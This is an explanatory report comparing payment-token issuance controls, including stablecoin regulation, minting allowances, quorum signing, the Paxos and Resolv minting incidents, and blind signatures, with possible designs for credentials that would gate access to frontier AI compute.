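# Payment-token issuance controls as a model for frontier AI compute credentials

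## What does it mean to issue a token for money or for compute?

A token is a digital object that entitles its holder to something, such as a dollar or an hour on a machine. Its issuer is the party whose signature or record makes it valid. Minting a token means creating a new valid one. Redeeming a token means handing it back in exchange for what it entitles the holder to. The issuer then cancels ("burns") the token so that nobody can redeem it again.

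Regulators already hold payment companies accountable for the tokens they issue and redeem. The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of compute, meaning processing done by AI chips, and several researchers have proposed that chips or data centres supply it in bulk only to users who present a valid credential. A compute credential is any token or licence that a user must present before getting compute. Its issuer could cheat or make mistakes just as a payment-token issuer can, which raises the question of whether the controls on payment tokens would also work for compute credentials.

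### One coin and one licence

In the 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum designed one of the simplest electronic coins. *UTXO in Digital Currencies* (2021) describes a coin in this scheme as little more than a serial number signed by the issuer. The issuer keeps a separate signing key for each denomination, so a signature from the ten-dollar key makes a ten-dollar coin.

Suppose a customer pays a bank ten dollars and the bank mints a digital coin by signing it. The coin is a file that serves as a bearer token, meaning that whoever has it can spend it. (Chaum also arranged for the bank to sign without seeing the serial number, using a blind signature.) The customer spends the coin at a bookshop. The shop can check the signature against the bank's public key, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the coin is unspent, because files can be copied perfectly. So the shop sends the coin to the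 bank at once. If the serial number isn't on the bank's list of spent coins, the bank credits the shop with ten dollars and cancels the coin by adding its number to the list.

Redeeming the same token more than once is called double spending. Issuers can catch it by checking each token at deposit, as here, or by keeping a public ledger where anyone receiving a token can check that it is still valid. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) finds both approaches in use. Stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum of ordinary money, use a public ledger and can change owners many times before anyone redeems them.

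*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a token for compute, a licence that an AI chip would need before it would run. The regulator mints one by signing a small file that contains a single chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks by which a processor paces its work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which is about a week of running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip's owner loads the file into the chip's memory and holds it there until it is needed. To redeem the licence, the chip checks the signature and confirms that the file contains its own identity number and a licence number higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number, which cancels the licence, and adds the cycles to a meter that counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it has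 another licence.

The steps in Petrie's scheme match those in e-cash well but not perfectly, and the comparison is an inference, since Petrie writes about export controls. Each licence works on only one chip, so it is not a bearer token and cannot be traded. The chip also redeems the licence on its own, so the regulator learns of a redemption only if the chip reports it. In e-cash, the bank learns of every redemption because shops return the coins to it.

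Chips could report by attestation, which is a signed statement by hardware about its identity, software or state. The chip signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps the matching public key on file so that others can check where the statement came from.

Attestation is often paired with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A customer can run a program inside one on somebody else's computer and use attestation to confirm which program is running.

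### Counting the supply

At any moment, every token ever issued is in one of three conditions, which gives the supply identity:

issued = redeemed + expired + outstanding

A regulator might issue 1,000 licences in a quarter, each good for 10^22 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and is the usual unit for the size of a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences with FLOP budgets like these. If chips have redeemed 620 licences by the end of the quarter and another 80 have expired, 300 are outstanding, and their holders can still use 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

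This identity can't check the issuer on its own. The issuer calculates "outstanding" by subtraction, so the books always balance. An issuer that secretly minted fifty extra licences and left them out of every column would publish the same figures. The identity becomes a check only when somebody else counts one of the terms. Suppose inspectors read the chips and find 670 redemptions, while holders can still produce 300 valid unused licences. With the 80 expired, that makes 1,050, fifty more than the issuer reported. Either someone minted fifty licences without recording them, or chips accepted some licences twice.

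A chip can also redeem a licence without doing all the work it permits. In Petrie's minimal design, a chip that powers down loses whatever remained of the licence it was using. If the meters are accurate, redeemed licences therefore give an upper limit on the work done, but not the actual amount.

### Four ways to fail

An issuer can mint tokens without authority, refuse to redeem them, accept the same token twice, or misreport its totals. Each of these failures means something slightly different when the token buys compute.

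Unauthorised minting of money puts unbacked tokens into circulation. Payment issuers limit the damage with a minting allowance, which caps how much one authorised party may mint before it needs fresh approval. Unauthorised compute licences would let chips run without a regulator's approval. Petrie worries about theft of the regulator's private key, because anyone who obtains it can make licences that a chip cannot distinguish from real ones. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them such as two thirds.

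Refusing to redeem a token is clearly wrong when the token is money. It is less clear when the token is for compute, because the power to stop computation is a large part of the scheme's purpose. Petrie wants regulators to be able to withhold new licences if a dangerous capability appears. A rule could allow this while forbidding them to dishonour licences already issued. In Petrie's design they could not do so anyway, because the chip redeems an issued licence without needing the regulator's approval. Owners could therefore stockpile licences against a future halt, so Petrie suggests making them prove by attestation that they have used their last batch before they get more.

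The analogy with money is weakest, at least for incentives, when a token is accepted twice. A bank that redeems the same ten-dollar coin twice loses ten dollars, so it checks for reuse. When a chip accepts the same licence twice, the chip's owner gains and the compute regulator loses nothing of its own. The hardware therefore has to do the checking. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends numbering licences in increasing order, so that a chip can compare each number with the last one it used, and giving each chip an identity that nobody can modify.

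AI companies could already misreport usage in a similar way. They bill customers by the text token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, and the bill includes hidden reasoning that the customer never sees. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing such services, points out that a false count leaves no signal in the model's output, so only the seller can see the true number. Anyone reading a compute issuer's published figure of "620 redeemed" would have much the same problem.

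### Why compute, and where the law draws lines

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast body of data, and for a frontier model it is one very large job. Running the finished model, called inference, involves a great many small jobs. Both happen in clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

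Those clusters make compute attractive to regulators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard argument. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, excludable because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are hard to detect, restrict or measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the supply chain is concentrated. Compute itself is also concentrated, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put American control at roughly 75% of the world's AI compute.

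The argument holds only for a limited time. Ansari says the main threats to compute governance include better algorithms, which need fewer operations to reach the same capability, and training spread over many sites. Ansari also thinks the period in which chip manufacturing stays concentrated enough to regulate is shrinking.

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide when extra oversight applies. Crossing a training threshold triggers reporting, evaluations and incident monitoring, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, April 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline puts its full effect in 2028,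 but enforcement against general-purpose models has already begun. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The United States has no federal counterpart. An executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above a threshold, and a later order revoked it in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's briefing from September, records that Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive framework. Three states have gone ahead with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares:

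- California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure.
- New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027.

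None of these laws requires a developer to present anything before a training run starts. New York's comes closest, but it registers the company, not the training run. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all depended on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. A compute credential would instead require permission before the compute is used, and the compute count would come from the permissions granted. That would be a much bigger intervention than any threshold now in force.

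### Three gates

A credential needs somewhere to be checked, and there are three candidates.

At the AI service, the company running a model checks a credential with each request. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, describe a system in which a user deposits money once and then makes many requests that the company cannot trace to the user or link to one another. A check at this point controls only inference by outsiders, not training or anything the company does with its own models.

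A check at the cloud provider applies to whoever rents the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives providers four roles: securing their customers' intellectual property, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Providers already do much of the recording because they log chip-hours for billing. They could add a know-your-customer (KYC) check, verifying a customer's identity before service as banks do. Ansari notes that checks at the provider miss organisations that own their chips, and that a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several others.

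A licence enforced at the chip would be the most complete gate, because it would bind even an owner with a private data centre, but it is also the least ready. Ansari says on-chip metering of FLOP still needs research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build it, then four more years for chips with it to spread. Petrie was more hopeful in 2024, suggesting that a firmware update might let existing chips support licensing within a year. But that design counts clock cycles instead of FLOP, and Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat it.

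### Has anyone proposed this?

No published proposal quite models compute credentials on payment-token issuance controls, but several borrow part of the idea, and governments in China already issue something that looks like it.

FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) reports that local governments in China issue compute vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, which companies redeem for data-centre time to train or run models. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026) describes a platform, launched by a Beijing development zone in July 2026, that automatically checks a company's credit and applies a subsidy of up to 65% when the company calls a model. These issuers already operate with eligibility checks and instant redemption. But companies can still buy compute without a voucher, so issuing too many would waste public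 money without loosening any restriction on access.

Other writers model compute controls on pollution permits. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits, with safer developers needing fewer permits for the same work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap inference but not training. Others treat compute as a kind of money. *Compute As Money* (2025) asks whether compute credits could become a commodity currency, and a Semafor column imagines text tokens as a global currency. An informal note called *Idea* sketches a "GPU compute stablecoin" redeemable for a set amount of inference. These currency proposals concern what compute is worth and barely address who may use it.

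The closest match is *Crypto-fed Computation*, a forum post that its author calls "still embryonic". Its simplest scheme gives a set of chips a cryptocurrency wallet holding COMPUTE tokens. The chips must burn a matching number of tokens to do a given amount of work, and they stop when the wallet is empty. An outside controller adds tokens to the wallet. Because the ledger is public, a separate monitor can track the tokens without being able to control them. The author was unsure how a chip could tell a real burn from a confirmation faked by someone who had intercepted the message.

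That post covers minting, redemption, cancellation and a public count, which make up most of a payment token's life cycle. But it has no rules for the issuer, so the controller may create any number of COMPUTE tokens and need not honour them. Its public ledger also exposes how much each wallet uses, which makes it unsuitable where usage has to stay private. Nobody appears to have published a way to apply the controls on payment issuers to whoever mints compute credentials.

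## How are issuers of payment tokens held accountable for minting and redemption?

Among payment issuers, stablecoin issuers face the most developed controls. Some are legal duties that a regulator enforces through reports and inspections. Others are limits in the software that creates the tokens, which rejects any attempt to exceed them. Two recent failures exposed gaps in both kinds of control. One issuer mistakenly created $300 trillion worth of tokens, and a thief used another issuer's key to create $80 million worth.

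### Permission to issue

The main American law on stablecoins used for payments is the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025. Only permitted issuers may issue these stablecoins in the United States. Exchanges and similar businesses may sell Americans only stablecoins from permitted issuers or from foreign issuers that meet certain requirements, according to *GENIUS Act Regulations* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC is a federal agency that supervises national banks and will now also supervise many stablecoin issuers.

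The OCC proposed detailed rules in February 2026 and issued its final rule in October. Both the rule and the Act take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Other regulators are further behind. The Federal Reserve was still seeking comments on its own version in late September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*). The OCC (2026) published the full text of its proposal, which details its approach, in the Federal Register on 2 March. The agency received hundreds of comments before it settled the final rule, so individual numbers in the proposal may have changed.

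Permitted issuers can be bank subsidiaries, other federally approved companies, or state-supervised companies. Under the proposal, a state-supervised company outside the banking system must notify the OCC within five days of passing $10 billion in outstanding tokens. It then has 360 days to comply with the federal rules. Otherwise it must stop increasing its total until it is back under the threshold, unless the OCC grants a waiver.

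The Act bars people convicted of certain crimes, including embezzlement and financial fraud, from running a company that applies for a permit. The OCC worried that a company could win approval with respectable directors and then pass control to people who would not have qualified. Its proposal would therefore require most buyers to give 60 days' notice, during which the agency could block the sale. A private company that issued compute credentials would need to be subject to a similar rule.

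### Reserves as a ceiling on minting

Once an issuer has permission, the law limits its minting mainly through reserves. Under the proposal, the following must hold at all times:

market value of reserves ≥ face value of outstanding tokens

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the assets that count as reserves, which include cash, bank deposits that the issuer can withdraw on demand, and US government debt that matures within 93 days. The issuer must keep these assets separate from its other property and may not pledge or reuse them.

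This rule caps the token supply without setting a fixed number. The OCC says there are "no hard limits to how quickly" issuers may grow, as long as they can still manage the reserves and meet redemptions. An issuer that receives another billion dollars can mint another billion tokens the same day. If somebody mints a billion tokens by mistake, the issuer is immediately in breach, but the reserve rule does not physically prevent the minting.

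Issuers also need to be able to access their reserves. In March 2023 USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, fell below a dollar after $3.3 billion of its reserves got stuck in the failing Silicon Valley Bank. The proposal includes concentration limits to address this risk, though the OCC had not decided whether to make them compulsory or just one accepted way to comply. Under these limits, an issuer with $20 billion outstanding would keep at least $2 billion immediately available, with no more than half of that at any one institution. No institution could hold more than $8 billion of the total reserves.

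The rules for reserve shortfalls are the most relevant to compute because they take effect without a decision by an official. An issuer must notify the OCC on any day that its reserves fall below the minimum, and it cannot issue new tokens until it fixes the problem, except to move tokens from one ledger to another without increasing the total. If the shortfall lasts 15 consecutive business days, the issuer must start selling its reserves and redeeming all its tokens without charging a fee, unless the OCC grants more time. The OCC applies these automatic consequences only to breaches of the reserve minimum and leaves most other breaches to its examiners.

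A compute issuer could face the same sort of automatic halt. The halt would need a measurable quantity to trigger it, and it is far from obvious what could back a compute credential the way dollars back a stablecoin.

### The right to hand a token back

Redemption discourages issuers from minting unbacked tokens because holders will eventually ask to exchange them for money. The proposal gives issuers at most two business days to pay. Issuers must publish their redemption policy, including all fees, and redeem any amount from one token upwards. Holders must pass the issuer's customer checks before redeeming, and the rule does not cover trades between holders.

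An issuer also cannot decide for itself to stop paying, because the Act leaves discretionary limits on redemption to regulators. The proposal adds one automatic delay for runs. If holders ask to redeem more than 10% of the outstanding tokens within 24 hours, the deadline becomes seven calendar days for all pending and later requests. The issuer must tell the OCC within 24 hours. It may not pay before the seven days are up unless the agency agrees that it can do so in an orderly and fair way, which prevents it from quietly serving favoured customers first.

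The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) states the right to redeem more strongly than the American proposal does. Holders of a token tied to a single official currency have a claim on its issuer and can redeem at any time, at face value, normally without a fee. The American proposal permits redemption fees in ordinary times. Under MiCA, an issuer's recovery plan can include fees, daily limits or a suspension of redemptions for times of trouble.

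The American separation between issuer and regulator would be useful for compute. By inference from the stablecoin rule, the organisation that mints licences could have a duty to honour every valid one, and only a separate public authority could suspend that duty when it needs to halt dangerous work. This would prevent the issuer from punishing or favouring particular developers and calling it a safety decision.

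### Who sees the figures, and how often

Each month, stablecoin issuers must publish the number of tokens outstanding and the composition of their reserves as of the end of the previous month. A registered accounting firm examines the figures, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify them to the OCC. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report faces criminal penalties.

The OCC proposed a more detailed, confidential weekly report covering issuance, redemption volumes and times, trading activity and detailed reserve data for each stablecoin. An examiner could use these figures to check each week that the change in a stablecoin's outstanding supply equals issuance minus redemptions.

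Checking the identity still requires a count from outside the issuer. A stablecoin's public ledger provides one, because anyone can add up the tokens on it. But the reserves sit in banks and custody accounts that the public cannot inspect, so accountants and examiners have to check them.

Dechert's *GENIUS Act*, another law firm's summary, also describes requirements for quarterly financial reports and an OCC examination at least every 12 months. Some smaller issuers with clean records could go 18 to 36 months between examinations. Examiners can demand access to employees and any type of record. Issuers with more than $50 billion outstanding must also publish audited annual accounts, unless they already report under securities law.

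In August 2026 a trade group for community banks said it had asked the OCC to finish the core rules before the weekly reporting regime, and to coordinate with other regulators, according to ICBA's *Comptroller* (2026). For compute, what to keep confidential would matter more than the schedule. A weekly total of licences issued and redeemed would reveal little about any one developer, but a breakdown by holder could reveal when a company had started a large training run.

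### Limits inside the token

The proposal gives much less detail on how an issuer should mint tokens. It calls for segregation of duties, secure management of private keys, and testing that smart contracts work as intended. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. For a stablecoin, it records balances and accepts or rejects requests. The OCC also expects issuers to have controls for problems with minting and burning, but it leaves the method largely to the issuer because the Act calls for principles-based standards.

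Circle, which issues USDC, publishes the code and design notes for its token, so outsiders can see one method in full. The contract splits power over the supply among several roles, each with its own key. A master minter appoints the minters and sets each one's allowance, which caps how many tokens it can create. Other roles can pause the whole token, block particular addresses, reassign the roles, or replace the contract's code.

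Suppose the master minter gives a minter an allowance of 100 million tokens. The minter creates 60 million for a customer, leaving 40 million. If it then tries to create 50 million, the contract rejects the whole request. To create that many, the minter needs a larger allowance, which somebody with a different key has to grant.

In Circle's design, burning tokens does not restore a minter's allowance, so the allowance caps the total the minter can create between approvals. The OCC's reserve rule instead applies to the net amount outstanding. This makes sense for money, because the issuer owes nothing on a dollar token once it is redeemed. But when a compute licence is redeemed, the chip has permission to do the work or has already done it. A limit on outstanding licences would therefore let an issuer approve unlimited computation, as long as chips redeemed the licences quickly. Circle's type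 of allowance is a better model for compute than the reserve rule, although Circle did not design it for that purpose.

#### Quorum signing

An allowance limits how many tokens a thief can mint with a stolen minting key, but the key that sets allowances then becomes the main target. Issuers can protect that key by requiring several holders to approve its use, for example any three out of five. The contract can check for separate signatures, or the issuer can split one key into shares that jointly produce a signature, so that the complete key is never in one place.

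If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each of five keys, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is:

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

That is about 43 times safer than relying on a single key, but the figure depends heavily on the keys being independent. Five keys on machines that the same administrator controls offer protection closer to that of one key. Signers can also all approve a transaction based on the same false information. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its signers used. The malicious transaction looked routine to them, and the required quorum approved it.

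#### Checking reserves before minting

A contract can also compare each request with the reserves before it accepts:

tokens outstanding + tokens requested ≤ reserves reported

The mint fails if the inequality does not hold. TrueUSD, a dollar stablecoin, adopted a check of this kind in 2023 using a data feed from Chainlink, a service that delivers outside information to blockchains. With this check, software enforces the legal ceiling and would catch almost any gross error.

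A smart contract that compares token supply with reported reserves is only as reliable as the reported figure. In September 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the companies behind TrueUSD had called it fully backed by dollars while putting much of the reserve into a risky offshore fund. The companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations. A contract can compare the two numbers correctly but can't check whether the money is safe, so someone has to inspect the reserve itself.

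#### Freezing and cancelling

When prevention fails, an issuer may be able to freeze the affected tokens. Circle's contract can block an address from sending or receiving USDC. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also destroy the tokens in a frozen address. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn tokens. The OCC's final rule leaves sanctions and money laundering to a separate rulemaking, in which the OCC (2026) has proposed to cross-refer to the Treasury's requirements.

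An issuer needs to freeze stolen tokens before the thief sells them, because cancelling them after the sale moves the loss to buyers who may have done nothing wrong. Freezing and cancelling also depend on a ledger that every transfer must pass through. Petrie's chip licences have no such ledger, so a regulator that issued a licence by mistake could only ask for it back.

### The 300 trillion dollar mistake

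On 15 October 2025 Paxos, which issues PayPal's stablecoin PYUSD, minted 300 trillion tokens, with a face value more than twice the yearly output of the world economy. The legitimate supply was under $3 billion, so the mint increased the total supply more than 100,000-fold. Paxos burned the excess about 22 minutes later.

Paxos said it had made a technical error during an internal transfer, there had been no security breach, and customers' funds were safe. Observers who read the ledger suspected that Paxos had meant to mint 300 million and had added six extra zeros. The lending service Aave froze its PYUSD market while the situation was unclear.

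Several of the controls above were either missing or too loose. The contract accepted the request to mint 300 trillion tokens, so the key Paxos used cannot have had an effective allowance below that amount, and there cannot have been a working check against reserves. If a second person had to approve the mint, that person also missed the extra zeros. Separation of duties is a weak defence against this kind of error when the second person sees only a familiar form containing a very long number.

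The public ledger let anyone watching PYUSD see the erroneous mint as soon as it happened, and people were discussing it before Paxos explained. Paxos said it had noticed the error immediately on its own, which may well be true, but anyone could use the ledger to check how much had been minted and that it had been burned.

A monthly report would not have shown the excess tokens, because they were minted and burned in the middle of October and the month-end balance would have looked normal. A weekly report of issuance and redemption should show them, as long as the issuer reports every mint and burn instead of the net change. The OCC's proposed halt on new issuance might have applied for those 22 minutes, depending on whether tokens in the issuer's own wallet count as outstanding, but it would have come too late to prevent the excess mint.

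A cap on how many tokens Paxos could mint per period would have prevented the error. If the contract had limited minting to 500 million tokens a day, it would have accepted a correct request for 300 million and refused one for 300 trillion, even if nobody had noticed the mistake. Even a very imprecise cap would have worked, because the mistaken request was 600,000 times this limit.

A cap does less against smaller errors, and an extra 100 million tokens would have fitted under this one. It also lets a thief take whatever it permits. If the allowance refills steadily, the most that a thief can mint is:

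allowance available at the start + refill rate × time until someone stops the thief

With a full allowance of 500 million tokens that refills over a day, a thief with 22 minutes could mint about 508 million tokens. Almost all of that comes from the starting allowance, so a smaller allowance would limit the theft far more than a faster alarm would.

### The stolen key at Resolv

Paxos was lucky that the tokens went to an address it controlled. In March 2026 a thief attacked Resolv, which issued a dollar-pegged token called USR backed by cryptocurrency and hedging positions. According to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, the thief gained access to a key that Resolv kept with a cloud provider and used it to mint about 80 million USR. The deposits behind those tokens were worth a few hundred thousand dollars at most. The thief took roughly $25 million by exchanging the new tokens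 for other assets, and the price of USR collapsed.

Resolv minted its USR token in two steps. A customer deposited money and requested USR, then a service run by Resolv set the number of tokens to issue and signed it with its key. The contract checked that the signature was valid and that the amount was not below the customer's minimum. It had no maximum, so it would accept a signed instruction to mint 50 million tokens for a small deposit.

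Checking that the new tokens were worth no more than the deposit would have stopped the theft, and the contract already had one of the two values needed. An allowance of 5 million tokens a day would have reduced the theft by more than 90%. Requiring several signatures would have made the key harder to misuse, but it would also have slowed down a service that has to respond to customers at any hour. Circle's arrangement suggests a compromise in which a single automated key can mint small amounts, but a quorum of people must approve any increase in its allowance.

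The same compromise would suit compute licences. A licensing authority that serves thousands of chips cannot have five officials sign every renewal. It could let a server sign routine renewals up to a fixed total of FLOP per week, and require the officials' signatures for anything beyond that. Someone who stole the server's key could then license no more than the week's allowance. This works only if something other than the server counts the licences, because a thief with the key could sign them on another machine and never update the count. A stablecoin's contract keeps that count, but Petrie's chips have no shared total.

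### Which controls stop a bad mint?

A control prevents wrongful minting only if it can block a request before the token is created. Other controls detect the problem later, when the tokens may already have been transferred out of the issuer's reach. Accountability also depends on whether the issuer or its staff are at fault, because an issuer can remove many of the limits on its own staff.

| Control | Honest mistake | Stolen minting key | Dishonest issuer |
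|---|---|---|---|
| Minting allowance | Prevents mints above the cap | Limits the loss to the cap | Fails if the issuer sets the cap |
| Quorum signing | Prevents it only if a signer notices | Prevents it unless the thief gets enough keys or fools the signers | Fails unless outsiders hold necessary keys |
| Automatic reserve check | Prevents mints beyond reported reserves | Limits the loss to any spare reserves | Fails if the issuer controls the figure or the code |
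| Freezing or burning | Repairs the damage if quick | Recovers tokens not yet sold | Fails, since the issuer holds the power |
| Public ledger | Reveals the mint within minutes | Reveals the mint within minutes | Reveals the mint but not missing reserves |
| Weekly report | Reveals it if mints and burns appear separately | Reveals it late | Reveals it only if someone checks the figures |
| Monthly report and accountant | Misses errors fixed before month-end | Reveals a lasting shortfall | Can reveal missing reserves |

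Circle's minting allowances protect the company against a careless employee or a thief, but they don't protect the public against Circle itself, which appoints the master minter and can replace the contract. For that protection, token holders rely on the law, outside accountants, and the ledger. A compute authority could improve on this by having a body that cannot mint set the allowances, and by letting neither that body nor the minters change the software. No stablecoin rule requires this separation, perhaps because reserves give regulators another way to catch a dishonest issuer.

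The public ledger would be the hardest of these controls to carry over to compute credentials. Outsiders could see Paxos's mistake because every mint was public and anyone could add up the supply. Tokens that hide who spends them need another way to prove the total supply. Without one, an issuer could mint too many tokens, by mistake or fraud, without outsiders noticing.

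## How can a token be checked without revealing who received it?

A stablecoin's public ledger links every token to the address that holds it. Chaum's electronic cash is instead designed to be unlinkable, meaning that nobody can connect a redeemed token to its issuance or to another redemption.

With an ordinary signature, a bank can record the serial number of every coin it signs next to the customer's name, then look up the name when a shop deposits the coin. A blind signature prevents this by hiding the serial number from the bank during signing. Chaum compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside.

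### A blind signature in small numbers

Chaum's method builds on RSA, a widely used signature scheme that works with remainders. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. If you raise a number to the power 7, then raise the result to the power 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 33, you get the original number back. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3.

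A user who wants a signature on the serial number 5, without showing the 5 to the issuer, picks a secret blinding factor, here 2. They then proceed as follows:

1. The user computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves 28, so the issuer returns 28.
3. The user divides by the blinding factor and gets 14.
4. A shop checks the coin (5, 14). 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

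This works because the issuer's secret power undoes the cube on the blinding factor. The issuer has in effect computed 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2. The result is therefore twice the signature on 5, and only the user knows to divide by 2.

The issuer's records contain 7 and 28, while the coin that comes back contains 5 and 14. A serial number of 8 with a blinding factor of 14 would also have produced the 7, as would any other serial number that shares no factor with 33, given the right blinding factor. If the issuer also signed a 10 for a different customer, a blinding factor of 29 would connect the coin to that request just as well. Every request in the records fits every coin, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the issuer match them.

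Anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11, which is enough to work out the secret key, so real keys are much larger. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, specifies 2048-bit keys, for which n has about 617 digits. The small version also lets users forge coins by multiplying signatures. Someone who has 14, the signature on 5, and 2, the signature on 8, can multiply them to get 28, a valid signature on 7. Real systems block this by signing a hash of the message in a fixed format. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, from which nobody can feasibly recover the data or find other data that matches.

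The issuer can't read what it signs, so the signing key has to indicate the token's value. Chaum's bank therefore had a separate key for each denomination. A regulator could blindly sign Petrie's chip licences in the same way, with one key for each number of clock cycles. But it couldn't tell whether the hidden chip number belonged to a registered chip or a smuggled one, which would defeat the purpose of an export control.

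Extra keys also weaken privacy, because a token is anonymous only among the tokens signed with the same key. If 1,000 customers are spread evenly over eight keys, each is anonymous among only 125. A dishonest issuer could give one customer a unique key and recognise all of that customer's tokens. Users therefore need a way to confirm that the issuer shows everyone the same keys.

### Catching a token that somebody uses twice

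The bank's list of spent serial numbers also works for blind-signed coins. Newer schemes call each number on this list a nullifier, which is used once and revealed by the user at redemption. If a nullifier appears twice, someone has reused a token, but the number doesn't identify the holder.

The server has to check the list for each nullifier and record it in a single step. Otherwise, if two copies of a token arrive at almost the same moment, the server could look up both before recording either, and accept both. The list also grows forever unless tokens have expiry dates, which would let the issuer delete old entries. At 32 bytes per nullifier, a billion redemptions would take up 32 gigabytes, which is manageable. IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026) shows a standards group finishing an extension for expiry dates in July 2026.

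This defence works only when whoever accepts the token can reach the list. A shop without a connection must accept a coin before it can check whether the coin has already been spent, and an AI chip in an isolated data centre has the same problem with tokens. In 1988 Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor published a form of electronic cash that handles this case by revealing the identity of anyone who spends a coin twice.

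A simple version uses a straight line. The user has a secret number k that identifies them, and each token has its own secret number a. At redemption, the shop picks a number x and the user must answer with:

y = k + a·x

One answer gives the shop a single point on the line. For every possible k, there is a line through that point, so the point reveals nothing about the user. Two different points determine the line and reveal k.

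Suppose the arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by 101. A user spends a coin at a bookshop, which picks x = 5 and receives y = 26. They spend a copy at a café, which picks x = 9 and receives y = 38. When both shops deposit the coin, the bank computes:

a = (38 − 26) / (9 − 5) = 3

k = 26 − 3 × 5 = 11

The bank looks up customer 11 and sends them the bill.

The user must also prove that each answer came from their own k, or they could reply with random numbers. Newer designs do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

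Offline detection identifies someone who spends a token twice, but only after the shop has handed over the goods. A bank can recover ten dollars from a customer it has identified. But a developer who redeemed one compute licence on fifty isolated chips would have done fifty times the permitted work before anyone compared the records. This suggests that offline detection suits compute only if the penalty is larger than the value of the unlicensed work, and that it doesn't suit work that is dangerous in itself.

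### Who checks, who signs and who accepts

A blind signature hides where a token goes, but somebody still has to decide who may have one. Privacy Pass, a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), separates that decision from signing and accepting tokens. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe three roles besides the user:

- The attester checks that the user qualifies, for example by confirming that they have an account, a genuine device or the ability to solve a puzzle.
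- The issuer signs a token for anyone whom a trusted attester has approved.
- The service, which the standard calls the origin, accepts the token and decides what the user may do.

When a user asks a service for something, the service replies with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts. If the user has no suitable token, they go through the attester's check and send the issuer a blinded request, usually via the attester. They then unblind the issuer's reply and show the resulting token to the service. When each role has a different operator, the attester may know the user's name but not the details of the challenge. The service sees a valid token without learning who passed the check.

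For compute, the attester could be a company that performs KYC checks, the issuer a licensing authority, and the service a cloud provider. This mapping is an inference. A cloud provider usually knows its customers because it bills them, so the benefit would be that the licensing authority wouldn't learn which approved developer was using its licences, or where.

The issuer relies completely on its attesters. If criminals get past one attester's checks, the service can't tell the resulting tokens from legitimate ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that services may have to stop trusting any token from that issuer, even those issued to users whom another attester checked properly. An issuer that accepted ten KYC companies would therefore be only as reliable as the worst of them.

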